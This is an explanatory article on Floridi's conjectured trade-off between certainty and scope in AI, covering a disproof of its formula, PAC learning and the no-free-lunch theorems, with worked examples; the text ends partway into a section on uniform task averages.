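# No-free-lunch theorems, the bias–variance decomposition and the trade-off between certainty and scope in general-purpose AI

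## What is the claimed trade-off between certainty and scope?

The certainty–scope trade-off is the conjecture that no artificial intelligence (AI) system can both handle a wide range of inputs and outputs and be certain to get them right. The philosopher Luciano Floridi published it in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2025, with a formula and an invitation to prove or refute it. Engineers had held the idea informally for much longer. Developers offer general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, for many unrelated tasks. The trade-off matters most when someone wants to use one of these models in a single domain where mistakes injure people, such as emergency triage or city driving.

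A pocket calculator and a chatbot are near opposite ends of the supposed trade-off. The calculator only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides numbers of up to eight digits. Its makers can state a rule that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, and check the circuit against it. The chatbot takes questions on any subject, including how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs twelve kilograms, and usually gives a good answer. But nobody has a complete list of the questions it will receive, let alone the right answers, and a parent reading the reply can't tell whether it is right. Many people now rely on chatbots in this way, and *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) treats it as an open question whether they are justified in believing what they read.

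### Learners, models and tasks

A *learner* is an algorithm that turns training data into a *model*. The model is the fixed function, possibly with random output, that the developer deploys. People call both "AI", but the distinction matters here because some of the theorems in this area are about learners, while a customer such as a hospital buys a model.

Suppose a learner receives 50,000 records of past emergency patients, each with the urgency level a senior doctor assigned, and produces a model that assigns a level to a new patient's record. The *task* consists of a rule for what counts as correct (here, agreement with the senior doctor) and a *distribution* of inputs, meaning how often each kind of patient turns up. The *error rate* is the probability that the model gets an input from that distribution wrong, so it depends on both the model and the distribution. A model that errs on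 1% of adults and 10% of infants has an error rate of 1.9% in a hospital where one patient in ten is an infant, and 10% on a ward that admits only infants.

Success on the 50,000 training records proves little, since a model could have memorised them. The model has to be tested on *unseen data*, meaning inputs that were not used in training.

A *domain* is a named area of use, such as triage. *Scope* is the range of tasks or inputs for which someone offers a system. *Deployed reliability* is how often a system in actual use, with its users and tools, gives acceptable results in a stated domain. It can be better or worse than the error rate implies, because a nurse may catch a wrong urgency level or misread a correct one. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, makes a similar distinction for software in general, between code that matches its specification and a system that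 is fit for its purpose. According to Shaw, the confidence required for a purpose depends on the consequences of failure and on how likely a person is to notice a problem in time. A chatbot that suggests doses to a pharmacist requires less confidence than one that controls an infusion pump.

### Floridi's formula

Floridi corrected the formula in August 2025, and the corrected version is the one that counts. Let M be an AI system that maps a finite set I of possible inputs to a finite set O of possible outputs. Its certainty is

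C(M) = 1 − (the highest probability of a wrong output on any single input in I).

C(M) is a worst-case measure. If a model always answers 9,999 out of 10,000 questions correctly and always gets the remaining one wrong, its certainty is 0, even though its error rate is only 0.01% when users ask all the questions equally often. If it gets that one question wrong in only three runs out of ten, its certainty rises to 0.7. C(M) doesn't depend on how often users ask the question, so it can be very low for a system that is very reliable in deployment.

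Scope in the formula is

S(M) = K(I) + K(O),

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it; no general algorithm can compute it, as Immediato (2025), in *Epistemic Trade-Off*, objects in a critique of the conjecture's practical use. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a very short program prints them, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. S(M) therefore measures how hard the two sets are to describe, which is a different thing from how many members they have. The whole numbers of up to eight digits make a set of a hundred million members with a one-line description.

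The conjecture is that there is a constant k, between 0 and 1 and the same for every system, such that

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" M. On a graph the boundary is a hyperbola: double the scope and the ceiling on certainty halves. Floridi draws two corollaries. A system with perfect certainty can have a scope of at most k, and a system with a scope above k must have a certainty below 1, so that at least one input carries some risk of error.

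Immediato (2025) proved in *No Universal Hyperbola* that the inequality is false as published, but the idea behind it may still be sound. Floridi suggests that the idea captures a deep constraint on AI, and writes that a proof would give it the standing of a law. One can also read the trade-off more modestly, as a pattern among the systems that people have actually built. That claim is much weaker than an inequality over all possible systems, and a counterexample constructed for the purpose does less damage to it.

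### The support for the conjecture

Floridi rests the idea on results from several fields. The oldest comes from the logic-based AI of the 1980s, in which programmers stored knowledge as sentences and had the system deduce what followed from them. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, showed that deduction gets harder as the language for the sentences gets richer. For example, if a database lists every university course with its department, the system can find the number of computer science courses by counting rows. If the database also includes a sentence such as "at least one of these two courses belongs to computer science", counting no longer works, and the system has to reason through cases. With the whole of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not"), no algorithm can decide in every case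 whether a sentence follows.

But this trade-off is between expressive power and computing time. Levesque and Brachman assume throughout that the system reasons correctly, and a richer language makes that reasoning take longer, possibly without limit. They do consider a system that stops after a set time and reports "unknown", but they dislike it because "we can guarantee getting an answer, but not the one we wanted". Even that system fails only by leaving a question unanswered, and their argument doesn't imply that a more expressive system must give more false answers.

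Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, provides a second kind of support. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) set the goal of AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematically specified requirements. The difficulty is in specifying the requirements mathematically. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay that Floridi cites, gives an example. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the Perseverance lander fail during its descent to Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that it would land. In one analysis quoted in the essay, software accounts for about 20% of the total failure risk of Mars missions, so flawless code would leave the other 80%.

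The example is an odd one for a trade-off with scope, though, because a Mars lander has a very narrow job. Physical conditions such as winds and defective transistors put the landing beyond proof, and such conditions affect narrow and wide systems alike. Some wide systems also have proofs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the case of seL4, a general-purpose operating-system kernel (the core program that runs all the others on a computer) that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. The resulting guarantee covers crashes and unsafe operations, but not whether the programs running on the kernel do anything sensible. So a guarantee can apply to a very wide range of uses if it guarantees little about each.

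Floridi also cites the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded. It relates the number of training examples to the error rate on unseen data. In the simplest case a learner chooses among H candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks any rule that fits all its training examples. Then

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough to make the error rate at most ε, except with probability δ that the training sample was unlucky. A richer set of candidates needs more data, and this is the parallel that Floridi draws. The amounts are instructive. With ε and δ both at 1%, a million candidates call for about 1,840 examples, and a million million candidates for about 3,220. The learner has a million times as many rules to choose from and needs less than twice the data. What it pays for richness is extra examples, and given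 those, the bound on its error rate stays where it was. (The number of candidate rules is also not the same thing as the range of tasks for which someone offers the finished model.)

The last piece of support is the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which, roughly, no learner outperforms all others when performance is averaged over every conceivable task. Of all the support, these theorems sound most like a general law against breadth.

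Floridi concludes that evaluators should interpret scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, in light of the domain in which a system operates, and should temper any demand for perfect accuracy accordingly. He also advises regulators to stop hoping for total certainty from wide-ranging systems and to ask developers to state their uncertainty, their assumptions and the remaining risk. This advice is sensible, but it would be sensible even if the conjecture were false, so it isn't evidence for the conjecture.

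### Two meanings of "certainty"

In the formula, C(M) depends on how often M errs on its worst input, whether or not anyone knows how often that is. Floridi's prose also refers to provable correctness, which requires that somebody be able to show that the errors are absent. Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) keeps the two separate in its definitions. It calls a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. A system may be accurate even when the available tools are too weak to show it, and people may trust an inaccurate system because their tests were incomplete.

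People rely on AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, although nobody has proved it correct. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and a high fraction of the predictions that researchers have compared with data were highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this track record justifies believing the next prediction, or at least taking it as an excellent approximation. Users have good evidence that the model's error rate on one task is low, which puts them somewhere between ignorance and proof. Evidence of this kind is probably the best that anyone can hope for from a large language model in medicine.

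### Four claims under one name

Someone who asserts that breadth costs certainty may mean any of four things.

The *existence claim* is that for every learner there is some task at which it fails. For example, a learner that favours simple continuations, given 2, 4, 6, 8, produces a model that predicts 10. That model is wrong on a task where the next number is 37, and a learner built to predict 37 would be wrong where the next number is 10. The existence claim does not establish whether tasks like the one with 37 ever arise in practice.

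According to the *cost claim*, a system that covers more tasks must do worse at each of them. For example, a 200-page phrasebook can cover only Spanish or give 20 pages each to ten languages, and the second version will be worse for a visitor to Madrid. Whether models face the same trade-off is both an empirical and a mathematical question, because their capacity is not fixed and what they learn from Spanish text may help with Portuguese.

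The *guarantee claim* is that wide scope rules out a guarantee of correctness. Engineers can prove that a calculator's adding circuit is right for all ten million billion pairs of eight-digit numbers, because one short rule determines every answer. No such rule exists for a chatbot open to any question, so there is no standard against which to prove its answers correct. Panigrahy and Sharan have a related theorem. Let A be a program that always stops, reads other programs and reports "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know", and let A never report falsely. Let G be a program that runs A on G itself, loops forever if A reports "halts", and otherwise stops at once. If A reported that G halts, G would loop and the report would be false. So A never reports this, and G does halt. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G halts, but A can never report it. The theorem limits what an accurate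 and trusted system can cover, but a system could answer "don't know" about this contrived program and still be both very broad and never wrong.

The *evidence claim* is that the wider a system's scope, the more evidence it takes to show that the system is reliable in every part of it. Suppose a developer tests a medical chatbot on 1,000 questions, with 20 from each of 50 specialties. If the chatbot has a 10% chance of answering any given cardiology question wrong, there is a 12% chance that it answers all 20 correctly and the test misses the problem. If all 1,000 questions were about cardiology, the test would almost certainly reveal it.

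Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a general-purpose model beat every specialised rival in every domain anyone cares about, the cost claim would be false in those domains, but the developer might still lack the test results to show it. A learner might fail only at tasks that never arise. A model might make no errors in triage even though nobody could prove it. The claims also have different practical consequences. A hospital that accepts the cost claim has a reason to prefer a narrow triage tool over a general-purpose model, whatever the tests show. A hospital that accepts only the evidence claim has a reason to thoroughly test whichever it buys on triage and to give little weight to its scores on law exams. Floridi cites the no-free-lunch theorems and PAC learning in support of a single trade-off, so each needs checking against all four claims.

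## Does the published formula for the trade-off hold?

The inequality C(M) · S(M) ≤ k in Floridi's *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) is false. Even some very ordinary systems violate it.

K is the length of a shortest program, but computer scientists use two rules for what counts as a program, and Floridi doesn't specify which he means. Immediato's disproof, a preprint of December 2025, therefore has a branch for each. Under the *prefix* rule, no valid program may be the beginning of another, just as no telephone number may be the beginning of a longer one. The machine can then tell where a program ends without a marker. Under the *plain* rule, any string of bits may be a program.

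### Prefix complexity: even the calculator fails

The empty program, which has no bits, is the beginning of every other program. If it were valid, no other program could be, and the machine could output only one string. The empty program is therefore not valid, so every description is at least one bit long. The scope S(M) is the combined length of two descriptions, one of the input set and one of the output set, so it is at least 2 for every system.

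Since k is less than 1, C(M) ≤ k/2 < 1/2. The formula therefore implies that every AI system gets some input wrong more than half the time. A pocket calculator with a correct circuit gets every input right, so its C is 1 and the formula is false.

The gap is wider in practice, because real descriptions take more than the one-bit minimum. If the shortest descriptions of the calculator's inputs and outputs came to 100 bits together, its certainty would have to be below 1%. Floridi's first corollary, that a perfectly certain system has a scope of at most k, applies to no system, because every system has a scope of at least 2.

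The conjecture covers only "sufficiently expressive" systems, and in a footnote Floridi excludes "trivial computational devices with extremely restricted domains". That could exempt the calculator, but SAT solvers are hardly trivial. These programs work out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula, and engineers use them to check chip designs. Floridi credits them with full correctness guarantees, and a correct one, like the calculator, has C = 1.

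### Plain complexity: a perfect system of any scope

Under the plain rule the empty program may be valid, so the one-bit minimum no longer applies. Immediato therefore constructs a counterexample, starting from a count of programs. Only 2^(T+1) − 1 programs have at most T bits, so at most that many sets have a description that short. Since there are infinitely many finite sets, for every T some finite set needs more than T bits.

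Let the outputs be such a set, let the inputs be any finite set, and let any rule assign one correct output to each input. Because both sets are finite, a programmer can write the whole rule as a table, and the system can look up each answer. The system never errs, so C = 1, while S is greater than T. When T is larger than k, the inequality fails.

Suppose a factory gives each of its 1,000 machines a serial number made of 1,000 coin tosses and keeps a list. A program that takes a machine's position on the list and returns its serial number is always right. Its output set takes nearly a million bits to describe, because coin tosses almost never have a much shorter description. Under the formula, its certainty could be at most about one in a million.

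This branch is the stronger one, because it also defeats most of the obvious patches:

- Raising k above 1 doesn't help. Immediato states the result for k below 1, but there is a list long enough to break the inequality for any constant, under the prefix rule as well as the plain one.
- Changing the units doesn't help either. S is in bits and k is a pure number, a mismatch that Immediato points out. With S in megabytes, the calculator would satisfy the formula. But a list of 10,000 serial numbers of 10,000 bits each has a scope of about 12.5 megabytes, and a program that looks them up is still perfect.
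- Nor does replacing worst-case certainty with average accuracy. The proof uses only one property of C, that a perfect system scores 1.

It also makes no difference whether "certainty" means being free of error or being proven free of error, because anyone can check the program's table against the factory's list line by line.

Floridi never formally defines "sufficiently expressive". Immediato takes it to include every system with finite inputs and outputs and a complete rule for the correct answers, and argues that a narrower reading would exclude the finite systems that motivated the conjecture. A defender could reasonably object that a lookup table isn't AI, but the table has an enormous scope by the conjecture's own measure, so excluding it requires some other measure of how expressive a system is, which would then replace S. And if the defender excludes every system for which somebody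 can write down the right answers, the conjecture becomes true almost by definition.

### What S and C actually measure

The serial-number program has a huge S but does only one thing. A chatbot can do many things and still have a low S. It reads and writes *tokens*, which are numbered chunks of text such as a word or part of a word, and its input set is every string of tokens up to some length n. With 100,000 different tokens and an n of one million, the number of possible inputs has about five million digits, but a program of a few lines can list them all, given those two numbers. The program would never finish in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The output set has the same form, so a chatbot's S can be about as low as a calculator's.

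Floridi expects K(I) and K(O) to be very large for the language model GPT-4. That would be right for most individual strings in the set, which are hard to compress, but the set as a whole is easy to describe. Similarly, "every possible book of 300 pages" is a shorter description than the full text of a hundred particular novels.

The measure can even assign a larger scope to a narrower system. Suppose a hospital restricts its chatbot to 5,000 approved questions of about 100 characters each. A program that outputs the input set now has to contain the questions, which takes hundreds of thousands of bits even with excellent compression. By the formula, the restriction greatly widens the chatbot's scope and lowers the upper limit on its certainty.

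S also leaves out the rule that determines which answers are correct. Software that takes a scan and returns "yes" or "no" has the same S whether the question is "Is the top-left pixel black?" or "Is there a tumour?", because K(I) and K(O) do not depend on how varied or difficult the work is.

C has a different defect. It is 0 whenever a system always fails on even one input, however unimportant. Consider two medical chatbots with the same possible inputs and outputs. One always fails on a single string of gibberish that no patient will ever type, and is otherwise perfect. The other answers every question about chest pain wrongly. Both have C = 0, so C · S = 0 and the inequality holds for any S. Probably every chatbot in use has at least one input that it always gets wrong. If so, they all satisfy the formula trivially, and their mistakes are no evidence that certainty falls along a hyperbola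 as scope grows.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so its chance of error on each input is either 0 or 1. C must then also be 0 or 1, with no curve between the two for the system to move along. A worst-case measure suits an engineer who wants to prove that a braking controller never fails, because the only question is whether C equals 1, but it doesn't help in choosing between two imperfect models.

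The definition of C also assumes that each input x has one correct output, Spec(x), which a request for a birthday poem does not have. Spec(x) could be replaced with a set of acceptable outputs, and the counterexamples would still hold, but someone would have to decide which poems are acceptable before C could be calculated.

### The earlier objection

Immediato criticised the conjecture in July 2025, before Floridi corrected it. Immediato quotes the inequality as 1 − C(M) · S(M) ≥ k, which rearranges to C(M) · S(M) ≤ 1 − k. The corrected version also sets an upper limit on this product, so Immediato's objections apply to it too.

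One objection is that K cannot be computed. Compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its complexity, so a safety auditor would have no reliable way to work out how low the ceiling on certainty was for a given product. This practical objection still stands, but Immediato went too far when he wrote that the formulation could not be "even proven or disproven", as his own disproof five months later shows. One can prove that complex sets exist by counting short programs, without computing the complexity of any particular set.

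The other objection is that C and S describe a system in isolation from the setting where it is used. Immediato, who has worked on automated rail systems, argues that operators, human oversight and changing conditions help determine both how reliable a system is and how widely people can use it. A hospital, for example, needs to know how reliable a model is in use, which C does not measure, and a better definition of scope would not fix that.

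### Can the formula be repaired?

Alberto Messina, who had found the errors in the first version of the formula, suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon's measure of information. Floridi agreed that this would be more practical but left the idea for Messina to publish. As of early December 2026, Messina does not appear to have done so, and Floridi does not appear to have answered the disproof or proposed a new formula.

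A Shannon version of the formula would have to include how often users send each input. Shannon's *entropy* measures how unpredictable the next item from a source is, in bits, and it is undefined without a probability distribution, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) emphasises in comparing the two theories. A thousand equally common questions have an entropy of about 10 bits and a million have about 20, so the formula would no longer wrongly count the hospital's restricted chatbot as wider than the open one. But the hyperbola would still fail for the calculator. If all pairs of eight-digit numbers are equally common, its inputs have an entropy of about 53 bits, and its C is still 1.

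The product form fails whenever a perfect system can exist at every level of scope. A true inequality needs to include something in limited supply, such as the size of the system. A one-gigabyte model with no access to outside data can't reproduce two gigabytes of random serial numbers without error, because a model that did would be a description of them half as long as the shortest possible one. This limit on what a model can cover without error follows directly from the definition of K. But it has no universal constant, since a larger model or a connection to a database moves it. It also applies only to arbitrary facts that a model has to memorise, which are a small part of what people mean by scope.

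Another candidate is the information in the question. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for a task as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where X is the input, Y is the target output, H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and I(X; Y) is the part of that entropy that disappears once X is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely correct doses of a drug, which makes H(Y) 3 bits, and a parent's question mentions the child's age but not the weight. If the age narrows the eight doses to two, one bit of uncertainty remains and R* is 2/3. No model can do better, however large it is, because the model sees only the question and its output can't carry more information about the right dose than the question does. (R* is a share of information, which is different from a success rate: a model that has to name one dose here will be right half the time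 at best.) If the parent adds the weight and that settles the dose, R* rises to 1.

Majumdar doesn't offer this as a repair of Floridi's formula, and it would be an odd one because it has no term for breadth. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code all have a ceiling of 1, and a model offered for all three has a ceiling of 1 on each. Pooling tasks can even raise the ratio. For example, if 1,024 equally common tasks like the dosing one share no answers, and the question always identifies the task, H(Y) is 13 bits. The question still leaves one bit open, so R* is 12/13 instead of 2/3, although no single task has become easier. The ceiling is informative only when someone calculates it separately for each task.

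Floridi predicted that a constructive counterexample would point to "a fundamentally new kind of architecture". Immediato's counterexample is a lookup table, one of the oldest devices in computing, and it gives no reason to expect an error-free chatbot. It refutes the inequality but does not affect the informal idea, because none of the four claims people call the trade-off depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Floridi wrote that, if forced to choose, he would expect the conjecture to persist as an "empirical regularity", which only measurements of real systems could support.

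## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

"No free lunch" is the name of several theorems about how algorithms perform on new cases. Some imply that every algorithm does equally well on average over all conceivable tasks, and others that no algorithm succeeds at every task. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first of these theorems about learning. All of the theorems rest on the same short argument, which *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains using bowls of oatmeal as an example.

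### A case with eight inputs

A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A fixed rule that the learner doesn't know determines which kinds are tasty. The learner is given the correct labels, tasty or not, for six kinds and has to label the other two. There are four ways to label those two, and all four fit the six known labels equally well.

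Suppose the learner predicts that kind 7 is bad and kind 8 is tasty:

| Kind 7 is really | Kind 8 is really | Wrong predictions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | tasty | 0 | 0 |
| bad | bad | 1 | 1/2 |
| tasty | tasty | 1 | 1/2 |
| tasty | bad | 2 | 1 |

The mean error over the four cases is 1/2. Any other prediction gives the same four errors in a different order, so every learner gets both bowls right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. Even if all six known bowls are bad, a learner that predicts the other two are bad does no better on average than one that predicts they are tasty.

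More data would not help, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows with a general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) rules fit the data, and at any unseen input each label is correct under exactly 1/k of them. So a statistician who starts out believing all rules equally likely, and has seen 999,999 inputs out of a million, will still give each label a probability of 1/k at the last one.

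### The Wolpert–Schaffer theorem

The general result uses *off-training-set error*, the probability that a model is wrong on an input from the task's distribution, given that the input was not in the training data. Wolpert leaves out the training inputs because repeating known labels isn't generalisation. Leaving them out matters a lot in the oatmeal case. Over all eight kinds, a learner that memorises its six bowls has an average error of 1/8, while one that ignores its data has an average error of 1/2. With realistic numbers of inputs, it makes little difference. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example, inputs have 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and there are fewer than a million training examples. Including the training inputs then changes the error by less than about one in a million on average.

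Now let there be two labels, any finite set of inputs and any distribution over them. The labels may be partly random: each input x has some probability p(x) of being tasty. The theorem averages over all such tasks *uniformly*, which means that every p(x) is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then, for every learner and any number of training examples smaller than the number of inputs,

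average off-training-set error = 1/2.

The proof considers a fixed training set and an input x outside it. The training data contain labels for other inputs only, and p(x) is independent of those labels, so the data carry no information about p(x) and its average is still 1/2. The model is wrong with probability 1 − p(x) if it labels x "tasty" and with probability p(x) if it labels x "bad", and both probabilities average 1/2. The average error on each unseen input is therefore 1/2, and so is the average over all unseen inputs, however the distribution weights them.

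The proof does not depend on how the learner works, so a learner that beats random guessing on some tasks must do worse than guessing, by the same total amount, on others. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, called this a conservation law. Engineers often choose between learners by *cross-validation*, in which they hold back part of the training data, test each candidate on it and keep the best. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that keeping the worst candidate instead would do equally well on average. He wrote that there are "as many" tasks that favour either method, using quotation marks because the count weights each win by its size. He concedes elsewhere that it is difficult to produce a task on which keeping the worst candidate wins.

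The theorem requires a measure of error that treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose a triage model assigns urgency levels from 1 to 5, and a hospital scores each mistake by the square of its distance from the right level. If all five levels are equally likely, a learner that always answers 3 has an average penalty of 2 and one that always answers 1 has an average of 6, so the first does better without using any knowledge of the task.

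The uniform average has drawn the most criticism. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accept the law but consider it relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert (2020) defends the average in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* as a mathematical tool that implies no belief about the world.

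### The worst-case version

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a version of the no-free-lunch theorem whose conclusion doesn't mention an average over tasks. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) verifies the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

Take any learner for tasks with two labels, and give it m training examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a task such that

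- some rule labels every input correctly, so a perfect model exists, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the random choice of training examples, the learner's model has an error rate of at least 1/8.

We can find such a task among the 2^(2m) possible labelings of 2m equally common inputs. The learner sees at most m of these inputs, so at least half remain unseen. For any unseen input, the labelings can be sorted into pairs that differ only on that input. Both labelings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner produces the same model for both, and that model gets the input wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labelings, the learner's error on each unseen input is therefore 1/2. Since at least half the inputs are unseen, its average error over all 2m inputs is at least 1/4. At least one labeling must therefore give an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that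 labeling is the task.

The numbers 1/7 and 1/8 come from turning this expected error into a probability. Suppose the error exceeded 1/8 with a probability p smaller than 1/7. The error is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/8 in the rest, so the expected error would be at most p + (1 − p)/8. This is less than 1/4, which contradicts the previous step.

The expected error of 1/4 depends on what share of the inputs the learner has seen. If there are ten times as many inputs as training examples, at least nine tenths of the inputs are unseen, and the same argument gives an expected error of at least 45%.

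The proof averages over labelings, but its conclusion holds however likely each task is. The theorem therefore proves that every learner fails at some task. That task depends on the learner, and another learner does well on it. A learner that ignores its training data and always outputs the right rule for that task makes no mistakes on it, although it fails at almost all others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard a similar statement as the valid lesson of the theorems, namely that no procedure that turns data alone into predictions performs well on every task where some other such procedure does.

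### The theorem that Floridi cites

Floridi cites *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) rather than either of these results. It is about searching for the input at which an unknown function has its lowest value, as a baker might look for the oven temperature that burns the fewest loaves. The algorithm tries an input, gets the value there, and uses all the values so far to choose the next untried input. Averaged over every possible function, any two such algorithms find equally good values in the same number of tries. Moving towards lower values is no better on average than moving towards higher values or picking inputs at random, because the values at tried inputs carry no information about the untried ones. The theorem covers only algorithms that start with no information about the function. Wolpert and Macready exclude "branch and bound" methods, for example,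 which use the values of partial solutions.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of functions, all algorithms have the same average performance if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling a function's values among the inputs always produces a function in the set. If either condition fails, some algorithms do better than others on average.

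### Can a learner exchange breadth for accuracy?

If the theorems also contained the cost claim, some learners would have to be broad and inaccurate and others narrow and accurate.

Consider tasks without randomness, where every learner trains on the same inputs and 20 inputs remain unseen. With two labels there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to label the 20, and the learner's model picks one of them. The number of labelings on which the model makes exactly j mistakes is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of 20. An error of at most 10% means no more than two mistakes, and the count is

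1 + 20 + 190 = 211.

So every learner has an error of at most 10% on exactly 211 of the 1,048,576 labelings, and at most 30% on exactly 60,460. If a learner's breadth is the number of tasks on which it meets some standard, all learners are equally broad at every standard and differ only in which tasks they do well. No learner can therefore trade breadth for accuracy, or the reverse.

The 211 successes are for only one set of training labels. With 100 training inputs there are 2^100 possible sets of training labels and 211 successes for each, which makes about 2.7 × 10^32 tasks. A developer can easily build a learner that makes no mistakes on a million chosen tasks, provided no two have the same training labels. The learner stores the tasks, matches the training labels it receives to one of them, and outputs the stored answers. Adding another task with different training labels doesn't change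 its answers on the earlier ones. The conservation law still holds, because the learner now does worse on whatever tasks it used to get right for those new training labels, but the developer didn't ask for those tasks.

Covering more tasks reduces accuracy when the training data doesn't distinguish between two tasks. If two tasks have the same training labels but opposite answers on all 20 unseen inputs, the learner produces the same model for both, and every answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The model could get all 20 right on one task and none on the other, or 10 right on each. This loss of accuracy comes from ambiguous data, and one more training example on which the tasks differ removes the ambiguity.

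The exact equality holds when the training inputs are fixed, but the Wolpert–Schaffer theorem fixes only the mean, which learners can reach in different ways. Suppose there are two inputs, and the learner receives the label of one of them, chosen at random. A learner that gives the other input the same label is perfect on two of the four possible tasks (both tasty, both bad) and always wrong on the other two. A learner that always predicts "tasty" is perfect on one task, always wrong on one, and right half the time on the other two. Both have a mean error of 1/2, yet the copying learner is perfect on twice as many tasks. Wolpert suggests that such "head-to-head" differences might some day justify cross-validation. They don't support the cost claim, because the copying learner is no less accurate on the tasks it covers and does worse only on the others.

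The spread of errors can also differ between learners that output probabilities. Let the error on an input be the probability that the learner gave to the wrong label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that predictions closer to 50% lead to fewer very low and fewer very high errors, while the mean stays at 1/2. For example, a learner that gives one label a probability of 100% on one of the 20 unseen inputs and answers 50% on the others has an error of 47.5% on half of all labelings. A learner that gives one label 100% on all 20 inputs has an error below 50% on only 41% of labelings, but on some of those it is nearly perfect. Here a learner can trade accuracy for breadth, but it does barely better than a coin flip on the extra tasks, and the theorem doesn't require this trade.

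Over an unlimited run of predictions, a learner can become broader with almost no loss of accuracy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on learners that predict the next item in an endless sequence of two outcomes, such as whether each morning's oatmeal is tasty. For every learner there is another that performs well wherever the first does, and also in some situations where the first does not. The construction is simple if performing well means making only finitely many mistakes. Let s be the sequence on which the old learner is wrong every time. The new learner predicts s until an outcome differs from it, and from then on makes the same predictions as the old learner. It makes no mistakes on s. On any other sequence it makes at most one more mistake than the old learner, because its only mistake before it starts copying the old learner is at the first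 mismatch. The new learner can be improved in the same way, so no learner is best.

This doesn't contradict the equal averages. Over any fixed number of mornings, the new learner makes one extra mistake on each sequence that differs from s on the first morning. These sequences are half of the total, and the extra mistakes on them exactly cancel the learner's gains on the other half. The new learner therefore gains breadth while making at most one extra mistake on any sequence, which is negligible over ten years.

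### Where Floridi's reading goes further

Floridi correctly reports that no algorithm outperforms all others across all conceivable tasks. He infers that "absolute generality inevitably sacrifices guaranteed performance on specific tasks" unless the designer builds in specialised assumptions. But generality sacrifices this guarantee only if a less general learner would have had it, and the theorems don't describe any such learner. The average error on unseen inputs is 1/2 whether there are eight kinds of oatmeal or eight billion possible inputs, so narrowing the set of inputs doesn't guarantee the learner's performance on the ones it hasn't seen.

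Floridi's exception for specialised assumptions also covers every learner in use, because any rule for getting from data to predictions has an *inductive bias*, meaning that it favours some patterns over others. The only learner with absolute generality in the strict sense would be the statistician who believes all rules equally likely, and who never learns anything about unseen inputs. On this reading the inference is right and important, since no learner can generalise without assumptions. But it only covers the difference between having no assumptions and having some. A hospital choosing between a triage tool and a general-purpose model has to compare assumptions that suit ten tasks with assumptions that suit ten thousand, and the inference doesn't help with that.

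He then writes that the theorems show the impossibility of combining "broad task-generalisation and maximal performance". If "broad" means all conceivable tasks, the worst-case theorem proves this. For any smaller range, the theorems do not rule out the combination, and the learner with a million stored tasks achieves it. Wolpert and Macready may have encouraged the stronger reading by writing that an algorithm that does well on one class of problems "necessarily pays for that with degraded performance" on all remaining problems. But the remaining problems include every arbitrary labeling of every input, and a specialist's successes have to be offset there just as a generalist's do. Storing a million tasks takes memory, and telling them apart takes data, so a learner that is short of either might do worse as its range grows. The theorems, however, do not limit memory or require a learner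 to divide its training data among tasks.

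## Do the theorems limit learners in the world as it is?

In the no-free-lunch theorems, all learners have the same average performance because the average weights every conceivable task equally. Critics object that the tasks people actually face are a tiny and very unusual subset. Wolpert agrees, but replies that this fact alone does not favour any learner over another.

### Uniform means random

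The uniform average is the error a learner should expect if a fair coin toss decided whether each kind of oatmeal was tasty. The tosses are independent, so the kinds already seen are no evidence about the others.

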